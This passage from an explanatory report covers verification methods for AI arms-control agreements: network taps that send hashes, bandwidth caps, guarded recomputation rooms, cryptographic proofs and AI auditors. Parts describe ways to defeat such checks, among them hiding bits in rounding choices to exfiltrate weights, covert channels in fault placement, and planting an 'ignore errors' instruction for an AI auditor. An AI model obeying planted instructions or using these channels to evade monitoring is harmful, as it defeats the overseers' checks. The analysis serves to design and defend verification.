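The pace of change in AI is a more practical difficulty. Diplomats would have to write a technical annex for equipment that companies replace every few years, and the Open Skies parties took years to move from film to digital cameras. The simulated detector looks for training steps lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, and new chips or training methods could make steps shorter or longer than that. Kimpson's alarm needs new recordings whenever the host declares a new kind of work, which a large company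 might do every week.

Negotiators could partly avoid this by specifying a limit on what the device can reveal instead of the device itself. The Votkinsk annex specified the machine, whereas Open Skies fixed a resolution and let its commission decide how to test for it. An AI agreement could follow Open Skies by stating that a meter must not reveal any variation faster than an agreed rate, and let a joint technical body choose the instruments and revise the rate. That body would need the power to act without new ratification by each state. A host might refuse this, because the body could later vote to allow faster meters.

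## Network taps and bandwidth limits in AI data centers

A network tap could supply much better evidence than a power meter because the data passing through a cable include customers' questions and the model's answers. For the same reason, a host has more to fear from a tap than from a camera or a meter.

The traffic a tap picks up depends on which cable it is attached to. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes three main kinds. Cables to the outside world carry customers' questions, the answers, and commands and training scripts from the host's own staff. Cables to the storage machines carry training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A rival that copied the weights could run the model without paying to train it. Cables between the chips carry intermediate results, from which a skilled rival could probably work out some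 of the host's methods.

A network tap has to limit what the inspector learns by processing the data, as an information barrier does for warheads. A camera can have a coarse lens and a meter can average its readings, but a blurred copy of a data file would be useless as evidence. The tap can send the inspector a short code in place of the data, or it can ignore the content and only measure or cap how much data moves.

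### A short code for each record

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending hashes, which Osiris also uses to expose changes to its stored spectra. A hash has the same length however long the file is.

A toy hash function shows the idea. Number the letters from 1 to 26 and start from zero. For each letter of a word, add its number to the running total, square the result, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. For the word CAT:

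C: 0 + 3 = 3, and 3 squared is 9

A: 9 + 1 = 10, and 10 squared is 100

T: 100 + 20 = 120, and 120 squared is 14,400, which leaves a remainder of 442

The code for CAT is 442. Changing one letter changes the code completely, since CAR gives 963 and BAT gives 31.

Suppose the host sends the word CAT through a monitored cable and the inspector receives only the code 442. A month later, the inspector asks for the word. If the host hands over CAT, the inspector recomputes the code and gets 442 again. If the host claims the word was CAR, the code is 963 and the inspector knows something is wrong. The code serves as a cryptographic commitment, like those proposed for warhead records.

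The toy function has fewer than a thousand possible codes, so a cheat could search for another word with the same code. The letters AIT, for example, also give 442. The hash functions that Cankaya and colleagues have in mind produce 256-bit codes, of which there are about 10^77, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

### What reaches the inspector

The proposed device sits on every cable between the data center and the outside world. A customer's question arrives encrypted, and the host's equipment decrypts it shortly before it reaches the device. (If the host also encrypts traffic inside the building, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the host has to keep the keys.)

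Data travel in small units called packets. The device overwrites the parts of each packet's label that a cheat could use to hide a message, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either. A processor computes one hash per group of packets and sends it to the inspector over a separate fibre. The question goes on to the chips, and the answer returns by the same route.

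The host stores the questions and answers, and the inspector stores the hashes. At any later date, the inspector can pick some of the hashes and demand the corresponding data. The host must then supply the data to a closed facility, which checks it and releases only an agreed result.

The host needs an index to find the data behind each hash. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 packets to a hash and one token, a word or part of a word, in each packet. Two questions produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts at token 31 of the second answer. If the inspector demands the data behind the first hash, the host has to supply both questions and the exact sequence of 150 tokens. Putting more packets in each group means fewer hashes to store but more data to check at each demand, so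 with one hash a month, a single demand would cover a whole month of traffic.

| Stage | What the host has | What the inspector gets |
|---|---|---|
| A question enters the data center | The question in readable form | Nothing |
| The device hashes the packets | The packets and a copy of every hash | The hashes and the time each one arrived |
| Both sides keep their records | Questions, answers and the index | Nothing more, unless the host adds labels |
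| The inspector demands some data | The hashes that the inspector chose | Whether the host produced data that match |
| The closed facility checks the data | The data and the agreed result | The agreed result |

If each hash covers 150 packets, a thousand hashes mean 150,000 packets, so the inspector could probably still tell from the hashes alone how busy the data center was from hour to hour. A slow power meter would reveal much the same thing.

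A hash does not show whether the data behind it are a customer's answer or a software update. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes a system in which the host can label hashes, for example to mark a run of them as a file download. Labels reveal a little more about the host's business, but they help the inspector make a sensible choice of which data to demand, and the closed facility can check whether they are true.

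Storage looks affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of packaging around every token. In a year the host would have to store about 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. They estimate that this is less than 1 percent of the cost of a data center that size. The inspector would need 200 petabytes to store a hash of every packet, but only about 1.3 petabytes to store one hash per 150 packets.

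Keeping the records free of errors is the harder problem. One wrong digit in a stored answer changes its hash completely, so the inspector can't tell a damaged disk from a forged record. Cankaya's overview proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what false alarms look like. It also proposes agreeing on a procedure for gradually disclosing more until both sides know the cause, but it doesn't specify that procedure.

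### Records short enough to guess

An inspector cannot run a hash backwards, but can guess at the data and check whether its hash matches. A computer could try all 17,576 combinations of three letters on the toy function in an instant. A language model has a vocabulary of roughly 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token and its standard packaging, the inspector could hash all the possibilities once and then read every answer.

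Cankaya and colleagues estimate how long a record has to be to prevent this. They assume the inspector has a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, the speed of specialised Bitcoin-mining hardware. They also assume that only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point, since most would make no sense after the ones before them. The chip could then try every six-token record in about an hour and a half, and every seven-token record in about two months. Ten-token records would take about 160 million years, so they recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet.

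Ten-token records are less safe than they appear. If only 100 tokens were plausible at each point, as in a form letter or a polite opening phrase, the same chip could try every plausible ten-token record in about six days. The other suggestion, hashing about 100 packets together, is much safer. The packaging usually includes details that an outsider can't easily predict, such as the time of the answer. Without such details, an inspector who already had a copy of a document could hash it and learn whether it had passed through the cable.

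### Each side watches the other's chips

In warhead verification, the host and the inspector needed a device that both could trust, but they never fully managed to build one. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the need for a shared device. Attackers can sabotage a chip during manufacture in ways that are almost impossible to see, for instance by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon without altering the layout. Each side in their design therefore relies only on its own processors and monitors what the other side's processors send.

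The monitoring depends on optical splitters. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that part of the light in one crosses into the other. It contains no electronics or software, so both sides can examine it under a microscope.

The processor that computes the hashes belongs to the inspector, so the host will worry that it sends out more than hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fibre therefore gives the host a copy of everything the processor transmits. The host has its own copy of the packets, so it can recompute each hash and compare it with what the processor sent.

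The processor might still hide a message in the exact timing or colour of its light. To remove this risk, the host puts its own box on the fibre, which converts the light into an electrical signal and then sends it on as new light at regular intervals. The box could alter the hashes, so a second splitter after it lets the inspector compare the box's output with its input.

The device also needs random numbers to overwrite the packet labels. The host and the inspector choose these together, because either could hide a message in numbers it chose alone. Suppose the host picks 0110 and the inspector picks 1010. They exchange hashes of their numbers before revealing them, so neither can change its choice after seeing the other's. They then write a 1 wherever the two numbers differ and a 0 wherever they agree, which gives 1100. In practice, the numbers would be much longer, because anyone could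 guess a four-digit one from its hash.

In missile inspections, much depended on who had last examined the detector in private. That matters less here because both sides check the output continuously. The inspector's processor still handles readable data and may retain some of it, so the host would probably not let a used tap leave the building, as with warhead instruments. A splitter also only reveals a leak, and the data may already have left by then. The host's box could check each hash before passing it on, which would add a short delay.

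Nobody has settled what happens when the two sides' processors disagree. An alarm has to reach the inspector, but the host could try to block it, and the inspector's device could leak secrets through repeated false alarms. Cankaya's overview lists the alarm line as an open question.

### Why a tap has to cover every cable

Matching records show only what passed through the taps. If the host had another way to move data, it could train a banned model in secret and take the result out unrecorded. Even if taps covered every cable at the edge of the building, they would not directly stop secret work inside, but they would make it hard to get the results out. If the inspector also checked enough records, the chips would have had little time for undeclared work.

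The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, considers how to close off other routes for leaking data in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). Its proposed defenses combine metal enclosures, jamming, sensors, guards and surprise inspections. They do not have to stop every leak, because moving a fairly large model at 5,000 bits per second would take more than three years. MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost less than 1 percent as much as the computers it protected, but the estimate comes from a three-week study, and nobody has tested all the defenses together.

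### Counting the data instead of reading them

A much simpler sensor would measure only how much data moves between groups of chips. An interconnect limit caps that amount. This works because training a large model moves far more data than using one.

In a typical large training run, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different text. After every step they have to exchange and average their gradients, the adjustments each group would make to the model's numbers. Groups doing inference also hold copies of a model, but they answer different customers and don't need to exchange anything.

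Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion adjustable numbers. At two bytes each, the gradients come to 1.34 terabytes, which a group has to send and receive at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is roughly 270 gigabytes a second. For inference, they assume that a group of 72 chips handles up to 10,000 tokens a second per chip, at two bytes per token:

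72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.44 million bytes, or 1.44 megabytes a second

Training therefore needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic. The figures are rough, but the gap would still be very wide if either were off by a factor of ten.

### Tests on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by a member of MIRI's technical governance team, tested the idea on two rented servers joined by one network cable. Each server had two Nvidia A100 chips and ran a small program that recorded the traffic every 15 seconds. The researchers averaged the readings over five minutes.

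They trained two modest-sized language models across both servers, and traffic between the servers averaged about 1 to 3 gigabytes a second. When they ran a larger language model only to answer questions, the average fell to about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images produced bursts of up to 700 kilobytes a second, and generating five-second videos produced less. They concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte a second would let all the inference through and make ordinary training impractically slow.

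The measured gap probably makes the method look better than it is, since the servers received only about one request every two seconds in some of the tests. A busy commercial server would handle far more, and its traffic would be closer to the limit. The paper's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, 1.44 megabytes a second for 72 chips, already exceeds the limit, so the limit has to grow with the size of the group.

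Loading a model onto the chips also broke the limit, although it is a normal part of inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, or passing each model through a server that the inspector trusts.

The experiments also tested DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow connections. Each server trained on its own for 500 steps before exchanging results. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which would easily trigger an alarm set at 1 megabyte a second.

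A cap without an alarm would be less effective against this method. At 1 megabyte a second, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take about 116 days to send, which makes that run impractical, but the DiLoCo run's 100 gigabytes would take only about 28 hours. An operator willing to wait a day or two could have finished the DiLoCo run under the cap, at least for this small model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also set an alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, which would catch a steady flow at the cap (3.6 gigabytes an hour). The alarm would also go off if a server generated images at 700 kilobytes a second for a full hour.

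Amodo Design, an engineering company, built a different prototype in the same year. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it uses data processing units to limit traffic at each tray, the sliding unit that holds a few chips in a rack. Data processing units are network cards with their own processors, so the limit doesn't have to run on the host's main processors. That is a step towards a device that an inspector could own and seal, though such a card is a complicated programmable chip.

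### A cap for larger groups

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the company Lucid Computing, proposes capping the connection for each group of 72 chips, a group size used in large data centers, at 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second in each direction, averaged over a minute. That is about 1.7 megabytes a second per chip, compared with half a megabyte in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test. Lucid Computing calculates that the cap is at least twice what the heaviest lawful use would need.

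In addition to the cap, each group would have just enough memory to run today's largest models, so a secret model ten times larger would have to be spread over 36 to 71 groups. A router would also send each request to a randomly chosen group, which would make it hard for groups to pass work to one another in a fixed order.

Lucid Computing estimates that these measures would make training such a model at least 350 times more expensive. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from an AI-generated analysis, and nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it. It also depends on the bandwidth cap, and raising the cap to 10 gigabits a second would reduce it to 35 times.

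The host would give up some convenience. Chips inside a group could only answer requests, so web searches, code execution and other tools would have to run elsewhere. Loading a new 6-terabyte model at 125 megabytes a second would take about 13 hours.

### Which one a host might accept

| | Tap that sends hashes | Interconnect limit |
|---|---|---|
| What the device handles | The full content, in readable form | The amount of data, which the host can encrypt first |
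| What it could leak | Short or predictable records; how busy the site is | How busy each group is; the size of a newly loaded model |
| What it could miss | Data that go around the tap; secret work whose results stay inside | Training within one group; some kinds of later training; which model is running |
| How the host can check it | Recompute every hash | Send a file of known size and compare the reading |

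An interconnect limit is much easier for a host to accept. The host can encrypt everything before it reaches the device, so the device never handles a readable question or a usable copy of the weights. A device that enforces a cap need not report anything. If it reports totals, a sudden transfer of 1.3 terabytes into one group would reveal the approximate size of the host's new model. An alarm that signals only when traffic exceeds an agreed level would reveal much less.

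The two sides can also avoid having to trust a single limiter. Lucid Computing suggests that each could build its own and install both on the same cable, one after the other. Data would then move no faster than the slower limiter allowed, so a secret weakness in one would not lift the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's own program lacks this protection. It ran on the host's servers, and they describe it as trivially easy to fake.

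Like a power meter, an interconnect limit cannot distinguish an approved model from a banned one. It may also miss some newer ways of improving models, because they need little traffic between groups of chips. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scored attempts at tasks, consists largely of inference. Other methods adjust only a small fraction of a model's parameters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test the limit against either approach and accept that it may not work.

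Bandwidth limits have a serious weakness if an agreement is meant to stop all improvement of AI systems. If it bans only the training of new, larger models, a limit could provide most of the enforcement needed. An agreement about which models a state may run would need network taps, because only taps commit the host to a record of what each model received and produced.

### What exists so far

Stock exchanges, telephone companies and armed forces already use network taps. According to Cankaya's overview, the German stock exchange used 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt to record and time its traffic. The exchange could trust its own equipment, but a tap between rival states would have to work when neither side trusted the other's equipment.

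Nobody has yet built the complete device that Cankaya and colleagues describe. Their software simulation ran at about 39 million bits a second, while their example data center would produce about 320 billion. They expect programmable chips to close the gap, and calculate that hashing would occupy about 13 percent of a chip that costs around $4,000. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden messages from fast network traffic, but its owner has to trust it. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, an organisation called Ulyssean built a prototype with physical taps in 2025, and Amodo built one in 2026.

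The cost of network taps depends mainly on which cables the parties tap. Cankaya's feasibility note estimates that taps on the cables to the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the data center. This assumes that total traffic is no more than about a hundred times the traffic from customers' questions and answers, but nobody has published a traffic breakdown for a real AI data center. Tapping the links between chips would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent, and inspectors would probably have to copy random samples because those links carry too much data to record in full.

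A splitter takes part of the light out of a cable, and at the highest speeds the remaining signal may be too weak without an amplifier. Many of the shortest links use copper, which no passive splitter can tap. Cankaya expects devices that tap copper to need at least a year of preparation before manufacture, as well as cooperation from network chip makers.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a much smaller first demonstration, with one server that answers questions, one tap and one server that checks the records. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that about 40 people at a workshop in Berkeley discussed plans for tests of this kind. They weighed network cards with built-in processors, which are easier to experiment with, against custom programmable chips, which are easier to secure.

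## On-site analysis that reports only a verdict on AI workloads

The hashes from a network tap commit a host to its records, but checking whether those records break any rule requires examining customers' questions, the model's answers and often the model itself. The host won't show these to a rival's inspectors, who won't trust the host's own description of them.

Warhead negotiators faced the same problem and wanted a sensor that reported only a verdict. But a warhead detector compares a few numbers with a threshold or a template, which even an Apple IIe can do. Checking an AI system's work requires running the model again on a powerful, programmable machine, which is much harder for either side to inspect.

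In the overview that also proposed labelling the hashes, Cankaya suggests a guarded room inside the host's data center, so that confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The room holds at least three small computer clusters, with no network connection apart from a few monitored cables. The host, the inspector and a third party each trust a different cluster. The clusters use different hardware and software, and must all produce the same result before anything leaves the room.

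### From the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a model to translate a contract, and an agreement allows the host to run only models on an approved list. The tap hashes the request and the answer along with everything else on the cable. The host keeps the text, an index linking the text to the hashes, and a record of which model it ran and how.

A month later the inspector happens to pick one of those hashes. The demand enters the room through a one-way link, with a laser at the inspector's end and only a light detector at the other, so nothing can travel back through it. The host then supplies the contract, the translation, its notes and the model's weights.

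Each cluster hashes the text and checks that the hash matches the one from the tap. It puts the packets back together, runs the model on the contract, and compares the output with the recorded output. Then it checks whether the model is on the approved list and whether the customer's request was for a banned purpose.

If the three results agree, the verdict goes out through a box that the host controls, and optical splitters let both sides see it, as with the taps. If nothing is wrong, the inspector may get back only the hash it asked about. Otherwise, the message lists the hashes of the suspicious records.

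If the host's data are missing or don't match the hash, the host fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, the host may have lied, but its notes may also be wrong or a machine may be faulty. If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the two sides have to investigate. Investigating should be easier than after a "no" in a warhead measurement, because a host could probably disclose one customer's contract but could never open a warhead.

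As with warhead containers, the inspector needs only a sample. If a share p of the records is false and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 random checks have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false record, however many records the data center produces. The method works well against large-scale cheating but poorly against rare misuse. If ten requests in every million were banned ones, the same 3,000 checks would have only a 3 percent chance of catching the host.

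### Why a rerun can give a different answer

AI chips round their results as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101. A language model does billions of such additions for each word, and a tiny difference can occasionally change which word it picks, after which every later word may differ too.

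A host could exploit this by choosing between two almost equally likely words to send a hidden bit, then blaming rounding for any mismatch. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

One response is to tolerate small differences but measure them. *DiFR* (2025) tests statistically whether harmless numerical noise alone explains the mismatch or the provider used the wrong model or settings. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) develops such tests to catch attackers hiding a model's weights in its ordinary answers, and tries them on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. These tests can greatly reduce the hidden traffic but can't eliminate it.

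The alternative is to reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that standard inference software almost always gives results identical to the last bit if five things stay the same: the type of chip, the weights, the way the host splits the model across chips, the software versions, and the number of requests the chips process together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the host has to record one extra number for each step.

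The room doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In one test on the most complicated part of a small model, all 71 million intermediate values matched. A match also helps confirm the host's notes, because different software would usually leave different rounding errors.

Some software lets parts of a chip add their results in whatever order they finish, which makes an exact rerun impossible. One large model in Cankaya's tests had this problem. The tests covered only inference, and training software uses such operations more often. Exact substitutes exist, but nobody has shown the same emulation for training, which is a serious gap for an agreement meant mainly to limit training.

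Recomputing a sample takes fairly little computing power. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could recompute 3,200 requests a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. This excludes the overhead of imitating a chip, which multiplies the number of processors by at least ten. Ten times as many requests, each 100,000 tokens long, would take about 2,750 processors.

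### Who builds the machines

Each side builds or buys the cluster it trusts, as with the processors in the taps. Fast AI chips are too complicated for even their owner to trust fully, so Cankaya pairs them with a very simple computer that each side can secure. The simple computer sends the AI chip the inputs but not the result that the host recorded, so a sabotaged chip can't copy it. The simple computer then compares the chip's result with the host's.

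The inspector's main worry is that the room will report "compliant" no matter what the servers run. To prevent this, the inspector's own cluster must also produce the verdict, and a splitter shows the inspector what leaves the room. The host could still try to replace the inspector's cluster with a copy that always reports "compliant", so both sides need to guard it. They could also test the system by running a small banned job on the monitored servers and checking that the room reports it.

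Requiring all clusters to agree still gives a dishonest host some protection. A host whose cluster always reports "compliant" can't make the others do the same, but it can turn every real violation into a disagreement. With a third cluster, the host would be outvoted two to one when the dispute reached diplomats. Cankaya doesn't suggest who the third party might be, and two rival powers may struggle to find a state both consider neutral.

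The host mainly worries that the inspector's cluster will keep some of the data it reads. That data includes customers' text and the model's weights, so Cankaya argues that leaking even a few bits could matter. The room might hold only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than the rest of the data center.

The two sides can also wipe the cluster's memory in a way that both can check, by filling it with random data, which can't be compressed, and then asking for pieces of it back. If a cluster with a terabyte of memory secretly kept one gigabyte of old data, it would be missing a thousandth of the random data, and checking 3,000 randomly chosen pieces would have a 95 percent chance of exposing this. But a 32-byte encryption key takes up only one part in 31 billion of that memory, so the same check would almost certainly miss it. The host could ask for all the random data back,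 but storage chips may have spare capacity that this process doesn't reach, which Cankaya lists as an open problem. A cautious host would therefore keep the cluster in the building, like a used tap, and would probably destroy it afterwards.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that the inspector may have secrets too. A test for dangerous biological knowledge may contain some of that knowledge, and a host that has seen a test can prepare its models to pass. This conflicts with the three-cluster design, because the host's cluster has to run the same test and the host can presumably read it. The hashes partly solve the problem, because the host commits to its records before it sees the test and can't rewrite them afterward. It can still adapt future models. A test that is itself dangerous would need a machine that neither side could see inside.

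### Proofs in place of a room

A host could also prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer. The host would publish a fingerprint of the model's weights and later supply a proof for each answer the inspector picks. If the proofs are zero-knowledge, they reveal nothing about the weights, much as the blank neutron image reveals nothing about a matching warhead. The inspector's machines never handle the host's data, so nobody has to guard or wipe them.

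The technology has improved quickly. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that could prove an answer from GPT-2, a small model from 2019. This took about 22 seconds, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves answers from Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. It processes about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026).

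*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the computation needed to produce proofs as the main obstacle. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much chip time as ordinary inference. Solberg's own system, Sable, takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model without a proof. That makes proving every answer impractical, but an inspector needs only a sample. At 110 tokens a second, one chip could prove about 9,300 requests of 1,024 tokens in a day. If all the proofs were valid, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one request in 3,000 was false. Cankaya had calculated that a similar result would need about 100 chips, but that calculation assumed an older system, a smaller model, longer requests and older chips.

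A bigger difficulty is that FlashProve and Sable both prove a whole-number version of the model, because proofs handle rounded decimals badly. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. An exact check would have flagged all of these honest replies as violations. The host would have to serve the whole-number version to all its customers or accept a looser check that proves less. The whole-number version may reduce quality somewhat, though Solberg found only small losses on standard tests with two of the three models.

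*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove ordinary serving without changing it, but it leaves unfinished part of the argument that the proofs reveal nothing. Proving also took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. For training, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) adds up the times of separate operations measured on synthetic data, which is weaker evidence than proving a real training run.

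The proofs could also reveal a host's secrets. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that they would give away a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, or roughly two days at 9,300 a day. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof may leak information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve's users also already have the question and the answer, whereas a treaty inspector should see neither, so the proof would have to hide the text and show that it matched the tap's hash.

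### Secure hardware inside the chip

Some newer AI chips and server processors support confidential computing, which lets them run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor then signs a statement identifying the program. This should add little computation compared with a proof, since the chip does the ordinary calculation once.

This is the most mature of the three methods. Harack describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit, inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks such methods are good enough for commercial models but doubts they would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The host has the chip in its own building and can attack it for years. Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer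 that installed the signing key, and Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American.

For the most sensitive cases, Harack suggests a neutral data center that both sides oversee, where the host would bring records it has already committed to. This would again require a guarded room, with most of the same problems, but neither side would own the building.

| | Recomputation in a guarded room | Cryptographic proof | Secure hardware |
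|---|---|---|---|
| What the host has to trust | The guards, cables and wiping that stop the inspector's cluster from leaking | That the proof and its timing reveal nothing extra | The manufacturer, and the chip's resistance to attack |
| What the inspector has to trust | Its own cluster, and the guards who keep the host away from it | The mathematics and its own checking program | The manufacturer, and the chip's resistance to the host |
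| Extra computing | About 30 server processors or more for 3,200 typical requests a day | About 41 to 94 times the original work for each request proved | Probably small |
| Maturity in late 2026 | A working draft; researchers have tested some parts separately | Research prototypes, mainly for inference | On sale and in commercial use |

Recomputation looks like the best near-term choice for rival states, because it works with the chips and models they already use and lets each side rely on its own machines. Proofs would be better for the host if they could handle ordinary arithmetic and hide the text. Solberg's and Anthropic's results came within months of Cankaya's first calculations, so this assessment may soon be out of date.

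### When the rule calls for judgment

A cluster can check by simple comparison whether a model is on an approved list, but it is harder to judge whether someone used the model to plan a fraud or a covert influence campaign. With millions of records a day, the parties would probably have to leave that judgment to another AI model.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system of this kind. An AI auditor runs inside secure hardware, reads private files, and can answer questions only with true, false, unsure or error. Rowstron tested it on the code behind 21 computer science papers, with questions such as whether the code did what the paper described. The more capable version sends some of the private material to an outside AI company's model, which a government host would be unlikely to accept.

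The host can try to manipulate the auditor by planting an instruction such as "ignore errors" in the files. Rowstron doesn't think this can be prevented, since the auditor has to read the files. He relies on a signed record that stops the host from later denying that it supplied them, which helps only if someone checks again later. Cankaya's design lets the inspector have old records re-examined with newer software, so the planted text would have to fool future auditing software too.

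Mistakes are likely even without manipulation. Suppose the room examines 3,000 requests a day and one request in 10,000 breaks the rule. If the auditor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one lawful request in 1,000, it would raise about three false alarms a day and find a real violation about once every four days. Only about one flag in 12 would be correct, and each flag could lead to a dispute over a customer's private text.

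The three clusters also have to reach identical judgments, so the auditor has to produce the same results on different hardware. Whole-number arithmetic would suit it well because it avoids rounding differences between machines, and any slowdown would be acceptable because no customer is waiting for the auditor's answers.

### What a thousand answers can give away

A single yes or no carries at most one bit of information. If the inspector may choose the questions freely, a thousand answers can carry up to 1,000 bits, because there are 2^1000 possible sequences of answers.

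An inspector could use a series of yes-or-no answers to work out a secret. Asking whether the model has more than 500 billion parameters halves the range of possible sizes, and each further question halves it again, so twenty questions can pick out one possibility from about a million. An inspector could also ask for an encryption key one bit at a time, and a thousand answers would be enough for three 256-bit keys. Stealing the weights of a one-terabyte model, which contains 8 trillion bits, would take about 22 million years at a thousand answers a day. The risk is to the host's short secrets, such as keys, design choices, or whether a particular military unit uses the site.

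Fixing the questions in advance removes most of the danger. Suppose the only question is whether a record followed the rules, and the answer is "no" one time in a thousand. A thousand answers then carry about 11 bits of information on average, and the host knows what that information is about.

Rowstron limits the number of questions instead. Each question has four possible answers, so an answer reveals at most two bits and 40 questions reveal at most 80. That is too few to reveal a whole 256-bit key in one session, but four sessions could reveal 320 bits, so the limit has to cover the whole life of an agreement. Rowstron also suggests a fixed response time, such as 20 minutes, similar to the fixed counting time in TRIS, though the prototype doesn't have one.

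Even with fixed questions, the inspector's cluster could send a message by deliberately causing disagreements. Cankaya counts one bit for each such fault and proposes an agreed limit on faults. But the cluster can also send information by choosing which verdicts to spoil. With five faults allowed in every thousand verdicts, there are about 8 trillion ways to place them, so their placement can carry about 43 bits. Six rounds of a thousand verdicts would be enough to send a 256-bit key.

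The parties could instead release one verdict for each batch of a thousand records, which would cut the leak to about one bit per thousand records. If a batch failed, the inspector would know that something in it was wrong but not which record, and would need a further procedure to find it.

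## What a limit costs in detection

Releasing one verdict for a thousand records protects the host but gives the inspector less information. How much that matters depends on how often the inspector would catch a cheat without the limit, and how often it must catch one for the agreement to hold.

### The least detection a deal can live with

Coe and Vaynman argue that a deal requires monitoring that detects enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the host.

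Some invented numbers show how the conditions work. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100 to the two sides together. In a conflict today the host would get 20 and the inspector 70, and the conflict would destroy the other 10. With secret new weapons the host could get 60. Each attempt to build them costs the host 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success, and a gain one period from now is worth 99 percent of a gain today. The host stays honest if

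0.99 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10 ≥ 0.99 × 0.1 × 40 − 1

where τ is the chance of detection in each period. This holds when τ is at least about 22 percent. A limit that cut detection from 90 percent to 50 would do the deal no harm, but one that cut it to 20 would end it. The threshold depends heavily on what the deal saves. If a conflict would destroy only 5, detection would have to reach about 55 percent.

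The ceiling applies to sensors that also help the inspector in a war. With the original numbers, the deal fails if the sensor raises the inspector's expected result in a war from 70 to more than about 77, because no division of the 100 would then lead both sides to comply.

No government knows these values, but the INF talks fit the pattern. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own plants. In the second round, it asked for access to one production site and a sensor that would hide the details of permitted missiles. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still conceal some violations but judged the risk acceptable.

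Critics can object that the theory is hard to refute. Coe and Vaynman judge how dangerous inspections were partly from what officials said, and a government that didn't want a deal could also have cited secrecy as its reason. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully work on enforcing it. A limited sensor can remove an obstacle for governments that want an agreement, but it gives governments that don't want one no reason to sign.

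*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how civilian uses of a technology affect the chances of cooperation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a War on the Rocks article about AI, illustrates this by comparing missile silos with fermenters. A silo looks like nothing else, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The factory around the fermenter may also hold unrelated trade secrets. Daley places AI data centers between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the army.

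### Krass's question

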